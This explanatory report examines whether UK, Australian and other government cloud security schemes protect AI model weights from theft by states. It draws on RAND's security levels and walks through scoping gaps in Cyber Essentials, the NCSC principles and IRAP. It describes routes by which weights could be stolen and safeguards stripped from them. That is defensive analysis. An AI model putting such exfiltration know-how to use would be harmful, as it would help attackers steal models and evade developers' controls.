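# UK, Australian, German and EU cloud security schemes and the protection of AI model weights

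## What cloud security schemes check, and what protecting model weights requires

Governments use cloud security schemes to judge whether a computing service run by someone else is safe enough for official use. A ministry that rents storage, email or an AI model over the internet cannot inspect the supplier's data centres itself, so it relies on a common list of requirements and, usually, an outside examiner who checks the supplier against that list. The United States has FedRAMP, and its allies have their own arrangements. In the UK, Cyber Essentials certifies that an organisation has a few basic technical protections in place, while the National Cyber Security Centre's cloud security principles advise buyers on what to look for in a cloud service. Australia's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) provides government-endorsed assessors who report on a system, and each agency then decides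 for itself whether to use the system. Germany's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) sets criteria that auditors use to report on a cloud service. The EU has drafted a certification scheme for the whole Union, EUCS, but has not adopted it.

Governments now buy AI through the same channels. A buyer worries mainly about its own data: the documents its staff upload, the questions they type and the answers they get. The developer holds the model itself, in the form of its weights. These are also worth stealing, but the buyer never sees them and has no contractual reason to ask about them.

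### Why a state would want the weights

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model consists of. Training adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model produces useful output, and anyone who then copies them can run the model without its developer. The standard reference on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). It gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a US cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model. Those figures are old, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. A thief doesn't have to gather data, develop algorithms or pay for training, and needs only some computing power and a description of the model's structure, which it may be possible to infer from the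 weights.

Stealing a model's weights appeals to states partly because it could wipe out years of a rival's technological lead, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues. The agenda adds that theft is also attractive because many of a model's safeguards sit in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, so a thief can remove the safeguards and run or redistribute an unrestricted version.

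There is good evidence that the demand exists. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory on six Chinese firms that had drawn billions of tokens out of American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It produces an imitation without taking the original weights, so the advisory is evidence of motive, not of weight theft. But Anthropic reasoned in its August 2026 risk report that each legitimate or semi-legitimate route it closes, including distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, according to a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

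Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups go on for years before anyone notices.

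### Where the copies are

Developers constantly make copies of a model's weights. Training runs on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, and the software saves a snapshot of the model at intervals so that a fault does not destroy all the progress. A snapshot from late in training is very nearly the finished model. Researchers keep further copies in storage to fine-tune and study, and backups duplicate some of these. A machine also needs the weights in its memory to answer even one question, so a popular model sits in many data centres at once, some of them belonging to other companies.

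RAND identifies five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use by the developer's own staff, the public interface through which customers send requests, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. Here, "training environment" mostly means the first two, including their storage, their backups and the staff who can reach them. The boundaries of these environments keep changing. Anthropic's August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, gave the spread of new computing capacity across providers of uneven security maturity as one reason protecting models is getting harder.

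The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 ways of getting at weights, and warns that such a copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security. It counts one known case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day was permanently leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both were leaked through people outside the company who had been given access, without a break-in at a training cluster.

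The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and their size helps the defender. By contrast, someone can pass on a valuable research idea in a short conversation, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. A two-terabyte file takes under half an hour to copy over a link of ten gigabits per second, but about six months over one that the hardware limits to one megabit per second. Limits on outgoing traffic are therefore among the measures most characteristic of weight protection, and Anthropic lists them among its own protections. RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

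### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. The table's right-hand column gives one measure that RAND adds at each level, to show how quickly the demands grow.

| Level | Attacker | A measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs and best-effort encryption |
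| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff work with weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights not in production use kept on a completely isolated network |

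Two of RAND's security levels, SL4 and SL5, concern attacks by states. SL4 covers operations that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the few to which it commits its full effort. RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of those few. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5.

The scale dates from that year. RAND revised the document once, in June 2024, without changing the levels. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, built on the scale with five parallel levels for protecting research ideas rather than weights. Outside RAND, an industry task force is trying to turn the top level into something a developer could build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years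 ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft confines weights to sealed enclaves, each inside a single building, and requires anything too large for the enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

RAND offers its benchmarks as information and states that they are not a compliance regime, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is someone's judgement, and people dispute such judgements. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises the story and includes Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.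 That is a fair objection to the exact level assigned, but a weaker one to the main finding that the companies are vulnerable to state hackers. Anthropic says in its own August report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no other leading developer meets that standard either.

### What a certificate, a report and a decision are worth

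Nothing in the cloud security schemes corresponds directly to a RAND level. A supplier can show a buyer a document, but these documents differ in who vouches for them and what that person has stated.

Guidance, such as the UK cloud security principles, is advice that does not require an examiner. A supplier may describe how it follows the principles, and the buyer decides whether to believe the description. In an assessment, someone compares a system with a list of controls (protective measures, technical or organisational) and records which are present and which are missing. An assessment does not have to produce a pass or fail result, and an IRAP report does not include one.

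Certification goes further, since a certifying body formally states that an organisation or service meets the requirements. Cyber Essentials works this way, and EUCS is supposed to. C5 produces attestations, a practice that comes from financial audit. The supplier describes its controls, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether they meet stated criteria. Anyone relying on an attestation has to read it, because the auditor can report exceptions and the opinion covers the system the supplier chose to describe.

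Authorisation, by contrast, is a government body's decision to use a system and accept the remaining risk, based on whatever evidence it has. Only the authority that will bear the risk can make this decision, and it need not bind anyone else. An Australian agency that authorises a service based on an IRAP report does so only for itself.

People call all of these "accreditation", but the word has two established meanings. In international standards, a national body accredits certifiers and laboratories when it finds them competent, and the cloud service itself receives a certificate. Security officials have long used the same word for the decision to let a system or building handle secrets. The SL5 draft still uses it this way, calling the security officer who approves a facility the "accreditation authority". Suppliers also use the word loosely in sales material, and may advertise a service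 as "IRAP accredited" although the assessor has not accredited it. Readers can find out what a document means by checking who signed it and what it commits the signer to.

### Scope

Each of these documents covers only the scope of its assessment, meaning the systems, sites, staff and suppliers that the assessor examines. It contains no information about how secure anything outside that scope is.

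Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant to a ministry and asks for an assessment of it. The description of the service will probably include the web interface, the machines that run the model, the databases that store conversations, and the engineers who maintain them. An honest supplier and a careful assessor can leave out the cluster that trained the model, the research storage and most of the research staff without breaking any rules, because they play no part in answering the ministry's questions and never receive its data. The only weights the assessment covers are those loaded on the serving machines, and it covers them mainly because those machines are part of the service.

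Such an arrangement is a service-level scheme, which examines one named service offered to customers. An entity-level scheme examines an organisation, or a defined part of it, regardless of what it sells. In principle, entity-level schemes are better suited to protecting weights, because a training cluster belongs to the organisation even if no customer uses it. But an applicant may be able to limit the assessment to its head office and exclude the cluster. Schemes broad enough to fit every kind of organisation also tend to require little of each.

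The gap between the two kinds grows as developers keep more of their best work in-house. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI automates AI research, a leading model will provide more value inside the company than through paying customers. A service-level scheme would not assess a model with no customers, because such a model is not a service.

### Three tests for a scheme

Whether a scheme does anything to keep a state away from model weights comes down to three tests.

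The first test is whether the scope includes the training environment. A scheme meets it only if it requires, rather than merely permits, a developer to include its clusters and research storage, or at least if the resulting document lets a buyer see that the developer has included them.

The second test is whether the controls treat weights as an asset to protect. Some ordinary measures, such as prompt software updates and strong login checks, help protect everything on a machine, including weights. Others, such as separating clients' files and deleting them when a contract ends, protect customer data but do nothing for weights. To protect weights, the developer must also know where every copy is, require two people to approve access, let staff use the model without being able to take the file, and cap the traffic leaving the machines that hold it. A scheme can set strict requirements for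 customer data without including any of these measures. However, when a developer rents computing from a cloud company, the developer is the customer and its weights are customer data.

The third test is whether the scheme assumes an attacker as capable as a state. Some schemes name an adversary, and others only imply one through the checks they require. A questionnaire that the applicant fills in can catch carelessness, whereas RAND's SL4 benchmark, which is meant to prepare for an intelligence service, calls for testers with experience of such opponents, break-in exercises at the buildings, and repeated attempts to smuggle the weights out. Compliance with FedRAMP High, the most demanding tier of the American cloud scheme, is only one of roughly forty items that SL4 adds to the levels below. SL4 is the sensible threshold for this test because it is the lowest level that RAND aims at state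 operations, but the experts disagreed widely on what reaching it requires. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states.

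## The United Kingdom: Cyber Essentials and the cloud security principles

The UK government uses Cyber Essentials to assess organisations and the cloud security principles, which do not lead to a certificate, to assess individual services. Because Cyber Essentials applies to an organisation, it is more likely to cover a training cluster, but this depends on which company in a group applies and where that company draws the boundary of the assessment.

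### Five controls against common attacks

The government and industry developed Cyber Essentials to protect organisations of any size against the most common attacks from the internet. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, writes the requirements. The company IASME manages the scheme and accredits the certification bodies that issue the certificates. The requirements change every year, and the current version, 3.3, took effect on 27 April 2026, according to *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*, a notice on Northern Ireland's business advice site. Version 3.3 kept the same five core controls, but IASME's *Important Update* (2026) announced changes to the certification process and the marking.

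The requirements document, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), starts with firewalls. Every device in scope must sit behind one that blocks unauthenticated incoming connections by default, and an authorised person must approve each exception and record the business reason. The second control, secure configuration, requires organisations to remove unneeded accounts and software, change default passwords, and lock devices against anyone who picks them up. Under the third, security update management, organisations may run only software that its vendor still supports, and must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release. A flaw counts as serious if the vendor calls it critical or high risk, or if it scores at least 7 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

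User access control covers approving accounts, removing them when people leave, and keeping separate accounts for administrative work. Staff must use a second login factor wherever a system offers one, and always for cloud services. For malware protection, the fifth control, the organisation can choose for each device whether to run anti-malware software or allow only approved and digitally signed applications.

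These controls give weights some protection, because an intruder who guesses a password or exploits an old flaw can then take any file within reach. NCSC's definition of organisational data, "any electronic data belonging to your organisation", also includes weights. But the controls treat all of that data alike. Applicants don't have to identify their most valuable files or know where the copies are, because asset management isn't one of the controls, even though NCSC calls it a core security function. The detailed firewall rules concern incoming connections. No requirement caps outgoing traffic or makes staff get a colleague's approval before copying a sensitive file.

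Applicants can choose between two versions. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire about its systems, and an independent certification body checks the answers and may ask for evidence. For Cyber Essentials Plus, testers examine the same five controls by looking for vulnerabilities remotely and on site. Procurement Policy Note 014, *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), which tells departments when to ask suppliers for a certificate, describes the Plus tests as checks against basic hacking and phishing with tools that anyone can find online. It puts the basic certificate at about £300 to £500 plus tax for smaller companies, while the price of Plus depends on the size and complexity of the network.

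Both certificates expire after 12 months. Even before then, they are limited evidence because they show compliance only at the time of testing. The policy note points out that an organisation that stops installing updates may fall short of the requirements in much less than a year.

### Drawing the boundary

An applicant can certify all the IT infrastructure it uses for its business, or only a "sub-set", a separately managed part that a firewall or virtual network divides from the rest. Either way, it must define the boundary by business unit, network and physical location, and agree it with the certification body before the assessment begins. It must also give the assessor a reason for leaving anything out. NCSC recommends including everything and rejects any scope without the laptops and other devices that staff use, but sets no minimum share of the organisation that a sub-set must cover.

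An AI developer that takes security seriously will keep its training cluster on a separate network. Awkwardly, under these rules that separation also meets the main technical condition for leaving the cluster out of the certificate.

Company structure can also narrow a certificate's scope. PPN 014 explains that a certificate applies by default to the legal entity that supplies the goods or services, not to its wider corporate group. The supplier can restrict it further to part of that entity. The note therefore advises buyers to check a certificate's scope, and to consider whether other companies that will receive their information also need certificates.

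Inside the boundary, the requirements apply only to devices and software that accept connections from the internet, open connections to it, or control the traffic in between. NCSC defines a server as a device that provides data or services to other devices as part of the business, so the requirements would cover a machine storing training snapshots if it were online and within scope. None of the five controls applies to a completely isolated network, the kind that RAND asks for at SL5, because it has no connection to the internet. This is reasonable for a scheme aimed at common internet attacks. For similar reasons, NCSC leaves out attacks that someone can launch only from within range of a wireless device, although an intelligence service could send people close enough to launch them.

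The malware rule gives developers a practical reason to keep a cluster out of scope. NCSC offers the anti-malware option only for machines running Windows or macOS, and training clusters generally run Linux. A Linux cluster would have to use the other option, a list of approved applications, under which nobody may install an unsigned application. Researchers who constantly write and run new code would probably find it hard to work under this rule.

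#### Rented computing

Cloud services used to cause confusion. IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* explains that version 3.3 defines them for the first time and does not let applicants exclude them. Any cloud service that holds the organisation's data or runs its services is in scope. This is the most promising rule in the scheme for a developer that trains on rented machines.

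The ban on excluding cloud services has gaps, though. NCSC defines a cloud service as one that is available on demand, scalable, reachable over the internet and hosted on shared infrastructure. A data centre that a provider builds for one AI developer arguably isn't shared, in which case it would come under the ordinary rules for servers and the developer could leave it outside a sub-set. NCSC also doesn't explain how the ban applies when an organisation certifies only a sub-set. The natural reading is that the sub-set must include the cloud services it uses, but not those that only an excluded research division uses.

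Even when a rented cluster is in scope, the developer and the cloud provider divide responsibility for it. On basic infrastructure services, such as Amazon EC2, the developer alone handles user access, and the two typically share the other four controls. The developer must make sure the provider has committed to its share in a contract or in a document the contract refers to. The NCSC doesn't require anyone to inspect the provider's data centre.

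#### Custom software and outside staff

Web applications from commercial vendors are in scope by default, but their bespoke and custom components are not. For these components, NCSC recommends good development and testing practice and refers developers to a separate code on software security. This limit is sensible for most applicants, who write little software of their own. An AI developer writes much more, and the assessment does not cover the custom parts of the chat interface through which the public uses its model.

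The rules on people outside the company have a similar effect. An employee's own laptop is in scope if it can reach company data, but a laptop used by a contractor is out of scope unless the applicant owns it. The applicant must still confirm that the contractor's machine has the right settings, but can choose how. The leaks that RAND counts came through outsiders, so a scheme for protecting weights should examine this group closely.

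### When the government asks for a certificate

Since 2014 the government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, or show equivalent controls, for certain kinds of public contract. The current rule, PPN 014, took effect in February 2025 and applies to central government departments, their agencies and other public bodies, and the NHS. It covers contracts in which a supplier handles the personal information of citizens, government employees or ministers. It also covers systems designed to store or process data classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the three UK classifications, and contracts involving information about the day-to-day business of government. The rule would almost certainly cover a contract for an AI assistant that summarises a department's documents.

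Under the note, departments should not demand a certificate for every contract and must accept other proof that the same controls are in place. The note says the scheme "does not assure specific products or services being supplied", so departments that need that assurance should apply other standards. It adds that the government did not design the scheme for "more advanced, targeted attacks", and that departments will probably need additional controls for suppliers that run systems storing government data. By the government's account, a department that buys an assistant from a certified developer therefore has evidence about some of the developer's IT but not about the assistant.

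#### G-Cloud 15

Many public bodies buy cloud services through G-Cloud, a framework agreement under which the government admits suppliers and sets standard terms in advance. Ascertia's *What is G‑Cloud?*, a supplier's guide, gives 6 August 2026 as the start date for the latest round, G-Cloud 15. Crown Commercial Service, which ran the tender, has since become the Government Commercial Agency, according to Logiq, one of the appointed suppliers.

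Earlier rounds did not require Cyber Essentials. On 5 December 2025, the agency told bidders that it would now be mandatory in all five "lots" (categories of service) to reduce security risks in the supply chain, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Crown Commercial Service's *Framework Schedule 1 (Specification)* sets out the conditions for each lot.

| Lot | What buyers can get | Certificate | Are the cloud security principles a listed standard? |
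|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Computing infrastructure and platforms, including AI chips and AI platforms | Plus | Yes |
| 1b | The same, for data above OFFICIAL | Plus | Yes |
| 2a | Infrastructure software | Basic | No |
| 2b | Software as a service, including generative AI | Basic | No |
| 3 | Cloud support | Basic | No |

A developer that sells its own AI assistant would naturally apply for Lot 2b, where the minimum is a questionnaire. The specification does not list the cloud security principles for that lot either. The requirement for software suppliers looks weaker than before, since PPN 014 recorded that G-Cloud suppliers had to demonstrate compliance with the principles, whatever they sold. Buyers may still add standards when they run a competition, and the Government Commercial Agency's *G-Cloud 15* document list includes contract schedules for supplier-led and buyer-led security assurance.

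One clause in the specification could be used to protect model weights. It requires a supplier to meet any AI security requirements that the buyer states in the individual contract. A department could, for example, require the developer to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model. The specification itself sets no such requirement, so this protection depends on the buyer thinking to ask for it and having enough bargaining power to insist.

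Lot 1b comes closest to the way governments protect secrets. Suppliers need security-cleared staff and must have an accredited secure facility within six months of the framework's start. But the clearance rule covers the staff a supplier assigns to government contracts, who would not normally include a research team working on the next model.

Crown Commercial Service has up to 12 months from the award of the framework to validate certificates for Lots 2a, 2b and 3, and it suspends a supplier that cannot produce one, according to its *Key changes between the G-Cloud 14 and G-Cloud 15 Framework Agreements (v3.0)*. The rule for individual contracts is stricter. Under the agency's *Call-Off Schedule 27 (Cyber Essentials Scheme)*, the supplier must show the buyer a valid certificate before processing any of the sensitive or personal data that the scheme covers. It must also prove renewal every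 year, and the buyer may end the contract if the supplier does not. The schedule was optional at first, but the agency made it mandatory during the tender, according to its *RM1557.15 G-Cloud 15 Updates to Tender Documents*.

### A worked example: the London subsidiary

Suppose an American AI developer has a London subsidiary with 200 employees, mostly in sales and policy, with a few in research. The parent trains its models on clusters in the United States and runs its assistant from data centres in several countries. A UK department wants to buy the assistant, and the London company will sign the contract.

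The subsidiary applies for the basic certificate and puts its whole organisation in scope. Its IT manager answers questions about the staff's laptops, the phones they use for work email, the office firewall, and the online services that hold the company's documents. A certification body checks the answers and issues the certificate. If the department asks for Plus, testers also try common attacks on these systems. The department then has reasonable evidence that the London office is harder than most for an ordinary criminal to break into.

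The certificate accurately describes its scope as the whole organisation, but that organisation is only the London company. The clusters in the United States belong to a different legal entity. Nobody has examined those clusters, the parent's research storage, its backups or the great majority of the people who can reach the weights. A buyer who sees the developer's familiar name beside the words "whole organisation" could easily miss this.

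The few researchers in London log in to the American clusters from laptops that are in scope. A thief could use those laptops to reach the clusters, and prompt updates and good login checks make that harder. The cluster itself is in scope if it counts as a cloud service that holds the subsidiary's data. It probably doesn't if the parent owns the cluster and the weights. If the subsidiary kept its own copy of a model on an internet-connected server in London, that server would be in scope, and the same five controls would apply to it as to a server that stores invoices.

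The G-Cloud rules can also cover the parent, because a subcontractor that processes the data covered by Schedule 27 needs a certificate at the same level as the main supplier's. If the London company sells the assistant and the parent runs it, the parent handles the department's documents and so needs its own certificate. This improves on the default rule. But the requirement applies to the parent because it handles the customer's data, and the parent can meet it with a sub-set that consists of the machines running the assistant and the staff who look after them. The assessment would then include the copies of the weights on those machines but could leave out the training clusters, which are on a separate network.

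A parent company could certify its entire worldwide infrastructure, because NCSC's requirements set no geographical limit. The certificate would then cover every cluster with an internet connection, and a buyer could tell from the scope that the developer had left nothing out. The developer can therefore include the training environment in its Cyber Essentials certification, but neither NCSC nor the procurement rules require it to.

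### The 14 cloud security principles

Government officials once rated cloud services by "Impact Level" and accredited them accordingly. The cloud provider AWS told its public-sector customers that officials phased this scheme out around the time CESG published guidance on cloud security. CESG was the information security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a forerunner of NCSC. Under the new approach, each buyer judged services against a common list of principles. CESG's *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014) described each principle, set objectives for meeting it and listed possible approaches, with a warning symbol beside the riskier ones.

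The NCSC has since reworded the list but kept the same number of principles. Private firms use it too, and GRC Solutions' *Guidance for conducting your due diligence when outsourcing to a Cloud service* recommends it to any organisation vetting a provider. The principles fall into four groups according to what they protect.

| What the group protects | Principles |
|---|---|
| The customer's data, in transit, in storage and from other customers | 1 Data in transit protection; 2 Asset protection and resilience; 3 Separation between customers |
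| The running of the service inside the provider | 4 Governance framework; 5 Operational security; 6 Personnel security; 7 Secure development; 8 Supply chain security; 12 Secure service administration |
| The points at which users and outsiders reach the service | 9 Secure user management; 10 Identity and authentication; 11 External interface protection |
| The customer's ability to watch over the service and use it safely | 13 Audit information and alerting for customers; 14 Secure use of the service |

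#### How a provider shows that it meets them

A provider usually writes a document that goes through the principles in order and describes how it addresses each one. The government did this for its own hosting platform for public services in *How GOV.UK PaaS meets the NCSC Cloud Security Principles*. The document states that the platform complies and gives details such as which version of an encryption protocol protects incoming traffic. A reader can check these details against NCSC's guidance, but the claim of compliance comes from the operator.

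Suppliers' lawyers treat these documents with caution. Oracle's statement on the principles (2024) opens with a disclaimer that it is not part of any agreement and that customers should not rely on it when making purchasing decisions. The statement is still useful because it describes how Oracle encrypts stored files and separates customers' networks. Oracle also reports that the shared data centres it uses hold either certificates under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or independent auditors' reports. These give a buyer some outside evidence, although their purpose is not to test the principles.

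In the same document, Oracle puts principles 5 and 6, on operational and personnel security, under one heading. The text covers software flaws, monitoring, incidents and changes to systems, but not how the company screens its staff. Oracle may well have good answers about staff screening, but a certifying body would have sent the document back. When no examiner reads a statement about the principles, each customer has to notice any omission and ask about it.

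Government guidance leaves the assessment to the team buying the service. *Securing your cloud environment for services* tells the team to decide which principles its service needs, then find a supplier who meets them. If the supplier cannot meet a principle, the team should check whether it can meet that principle itself. Risk Ledger's *Understanding the NCSC Cloud Security Principles*, a guide from a company that collects security information about suppliers, breaks the work into steps: read NCSC's goals for a principle, compare the supplier's controls and documents with them, and ask for more evidence if what the supplier provides is not convincing. Other departments do not have to accept the buyer's judgement of the service.

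This arrangement suits a buyer with unusual needs and the expertise to ask about them. Under it, a department could treat the theft of weights as a risk to its own work and question a developer about it without waiting for anyone to amend a scheme, though little in the wording of the principles would prompt it to do so.

#### Customer data and the provider's own assets

The second principle, asset protection and resilience, sounds most relevant. Its current wording, as Oracle quotes it, is that "your data (and the assets storing or processing it)" should be protected, where "your" refers to the customer. An older version, in the government's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles*, likewise refers to "consumer data", meaning data that belongs to the cloud customer.

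Principle 2 gives model weights little protection, even if it covers the weights on the machines that run the assistant. It arguably does cover them, since the model is itself an asset that processes the customer's data, including every document a user uploads, and this is a fair reading. Under this principle, NCSC asks buyers to consider the location of the data and the law that applies there, the security of the data centre, encryption, the wiping and disposal of equipment, and resilience against failures. Data centre security protects everything inside, including the weights, but a provider could encrypt every customer's files and leave its own weights unencrypted without going against the principle. Copies in research storage fall outside even this reading because they process no customer data.

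The personnel security principle has a similar limit. It calls for confidence in provider staff who have access to "your data and systems", in the older wording that AWS's *Principle 6* reproduces, and recommends thorough screening and adequate training. This covers an engineer who maintains the assistant, but not a researcher who can copy an unreleased model and has never seen a government document. Companies tend to screen all their staff in the same way, so the researcher may be screened anyway. The more demanding precautions, such as limits on what one person can copy alone, would apply where the customer's data is.

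Under the supply chain principle, a provider should make sure that its suppliers support the security principles it claims to meet (AWS, *Principle 8*). For an AI assistant, these suppliers include the cloud company whose data centres run the model. A company that supplies computing only for training plays no part in the service, so a buyer following the principle would have no reason to ask about it. A thief could easily target a supplier that the buyer has never heard of.

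The principle on secure service administration protects weights more than the other principles do. AWS's *Principle 12* warns that administrators' systems have privileged access to a service, so an attacker who takes them over can bypass its controls and steal or alter large volumes of data. Weights are as exposed to this danger as customers' files. Giving administrators hardened, closely monitored machines makes it harder to copy a model from the servers that run it. However, the principle covers only people who administer the service, and not the engineers who administer a training cluster, who have just as much power over the weights there.

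A buyer might not hear about a theft of model weights. Oracle promises to notify affected customers of a confirmed incident involving the information it processes, and treats its wider history of incidents as confidential. A developer on the same terms would have to tell a department if the department's documents were stolen, but not if the weights were.

When the AI developer is itself the customer of a cloud company, however, principles 2, 3, 6 and 12 apply in full to the weights on its rented training cluster. They cover the data centre, the separation from other tenants, and the cloud company's staff and administrators. The developer has to compare the cloud company's claims with the principles and decide whether they are good enough. The UK department further along the chain has no contract with the cloud company for the training cluster and sees none of the evidence. The cloud company's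 security also does not stop the developer's own employees, or a thief using one of their accounts, from copying the weights out.

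## Australia: IRAP assessments and the agency's decision

An Australian government agency decides for itself whether to use a cloud service, as a UK department does under the cloud security principles. The Australian agency has more information, because an outside IRAP assessor has examined the service and written a detailed report. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on cyber security, runs IRAP and writes the *Information security manual* (ISM), the catalogue of controls that assessors use. IRAP assesses services, although an assessor may also examine quite a lot of the supplier's organisation behind a service.

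### The end of the certified list

ASD used to certify cloud services itself and publish a Certified Cloud Services List. It closed the list in 2020 and left agencies to decide on each service, using an IRAP report and new cloud security guidance. The program's rules are in ASD's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020), which ASD rewrote in mid-2026. Under these rules, ASD does not "accredit, certify, endorse or register any system", and it tells suppliers to withdraw advertising that claims otherwise.

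The Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its own agencies, requires an IRAP assessor to examine outsourced IT systems and cloud services up to the SECRET level. The Department of Home Affairs publishes the framework, and its notice *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) mentions coming reforms to the Hosting Certification Framework, a separate scheme for companies that host government data.

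While the list existed, one expert body reviewed each provider on behalf of every agency, and it could have asked an AI developer about its model weights. Today ASD can ask all suppliers about this only by adding a control to the ISM.

### The manual and the classifications

ASD publishes a new edition of the ISM every three months. Its opening chapter, *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), describes six steps: define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. An IRAP assessor carries out the assessment step. ASD labels each control with the kinds of system it applies to, from "non-classified" systems, including those of private companies, to TOP SECRET systems.

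| Marking | Likely harm if the information leaks | Who assesses a cloud service | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Limited damage to a person, an organisation or the government | IRAP assessor | The agency's chief information security officer |
| PROTECTED | Damage to the national interest | IRAP assessor | The same |
| SECRET | Serious damage to the national interest | IRAP assessor | The same |
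| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to the national interest | ASD's assessors or their delegates | ASD's Director-General or a delegate |

Large commercial cloud providers mostly advertise assessments at PROTECTED. The level describes the government information a system may hold, not the value of the supplier's own assets, so a developer whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce could sell an assistant assessed at OFFICIAL: Sensitive.

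### Following an assessment

#### Choosing an assessor

ASD endorses private security professionals as assessors. Candidates must be Australian citizens with at least five years' experience of the country's security frameworks, one recognised qualification in security management and another in auditing or risk. They must then take a course, score at least 80% in an exam and write a shortened assessment report. They also need a security clearance of at least Negative Vetting Level 1. Endorsement lasts two years.

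The organisation that wants an assessment hires and pays the assessor. For a cloud service, this is normally the supplier. ASD publishes a list of assessors but recommends none of them and takes no part in the commercial arrangements. At least seven business days before starting, the assessor must register the assessment with ASD and declare any conflict of interest. Assessors have a conflict if they, or a related company, helped to build the system or advised on its security, even if a different team did the work. ASD can stop an assessment if it isn't satisfied with how the assessor proposes to handle a conflict.

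#### Drawing the boundary

The assessor normally defines the boundary of the assessment, and a representative of the supplier agrees to it. The supplier may propose a boundary, but the assessor has to check whether it is appropriate. In the *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025), ASD tells assessors to consider the people, processes, technology and buildings that a system relies on or that affect its security. If engineers manage the service from the company's office network, that network and their laptops may be in scope. The assessor must also state whether the boundary covers the live service, a test version or a development environment.

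An assessor could argue for including a training cluster in the assessment, because an AI assistant relies on a model that came from the cluster, and anyone who tampered with the model there could affect the service. But the supplier could reasonably reply that it can bring a finished model into the service, check that nobody has altered it, and run the service from then on without the cluster. Most assessors would probably accept this, since ASD describes IRAP assessments as focused on systems and services.

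The boundary rules are still an improvement on a Cyber Essentials certificate. The report must state what the boundary includes and excludes and strongly justify each exclusion, so a careful reader in the agency can see what the assessor covered. The reader may still have to ask about the training environment, because an assessor who never thought of it as part of the system would not list it as an exclusion.

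#### Testing the controls

ASD grades evidence from poor to excellent. A written policy, or an administrator's word that a control exists, is poor evidence. A screenshot of the relevant setting is fair evidence, and looking at the setting in the live system gives good evidence. The assessor gets excellent evidence by trying to do what the control should prevent.

In one of ASD's examples, an assessor tests a rule that organisations should disable an outdated web browser. When the assessor clicks on the browser's icon, a message blocks it, but the browser runs when opened through the control panel. The control is therefore "ineffective", although the settings exist and the first test went well. A comparable test for model weights would be to log in as a researcher and try to copy a model file off the server.

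Besides "effective" and "ineffective", an assessor may record that the supplier meets the aim of a control in another way, that it has chosen not to implement the control, or that the control doesn't apply. The assessor may also record "no visibility", which means they couldn't get enough evidence. ASD advises agencies that they may treat this result as an ineffective control. A supplier that refuses to show the assessor something inside the boundary therefore can't keep the refusal out of the report.

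Assessors may take samples, for example of past software updates, but they may not use sampling to skip components that need individual examination. Their findings must be based on what the supplier has in place, not on planned improvements, although they may mention work that is under way.

#### The report

The assessor writes two documents. The security assessment report is for the people deciding whether to use the system. It describes the boundary, the system's strengths and weaknesses, the obstacles the assessor met, and recommended remedies. The controls matrix is for technical staff. It records, for each ISM control, the result, the evidence and its quality, and how responsibility is divided between the supplier and others. ASD tells agencies to get both documents and encourages suppliers to share them with potential government customers.

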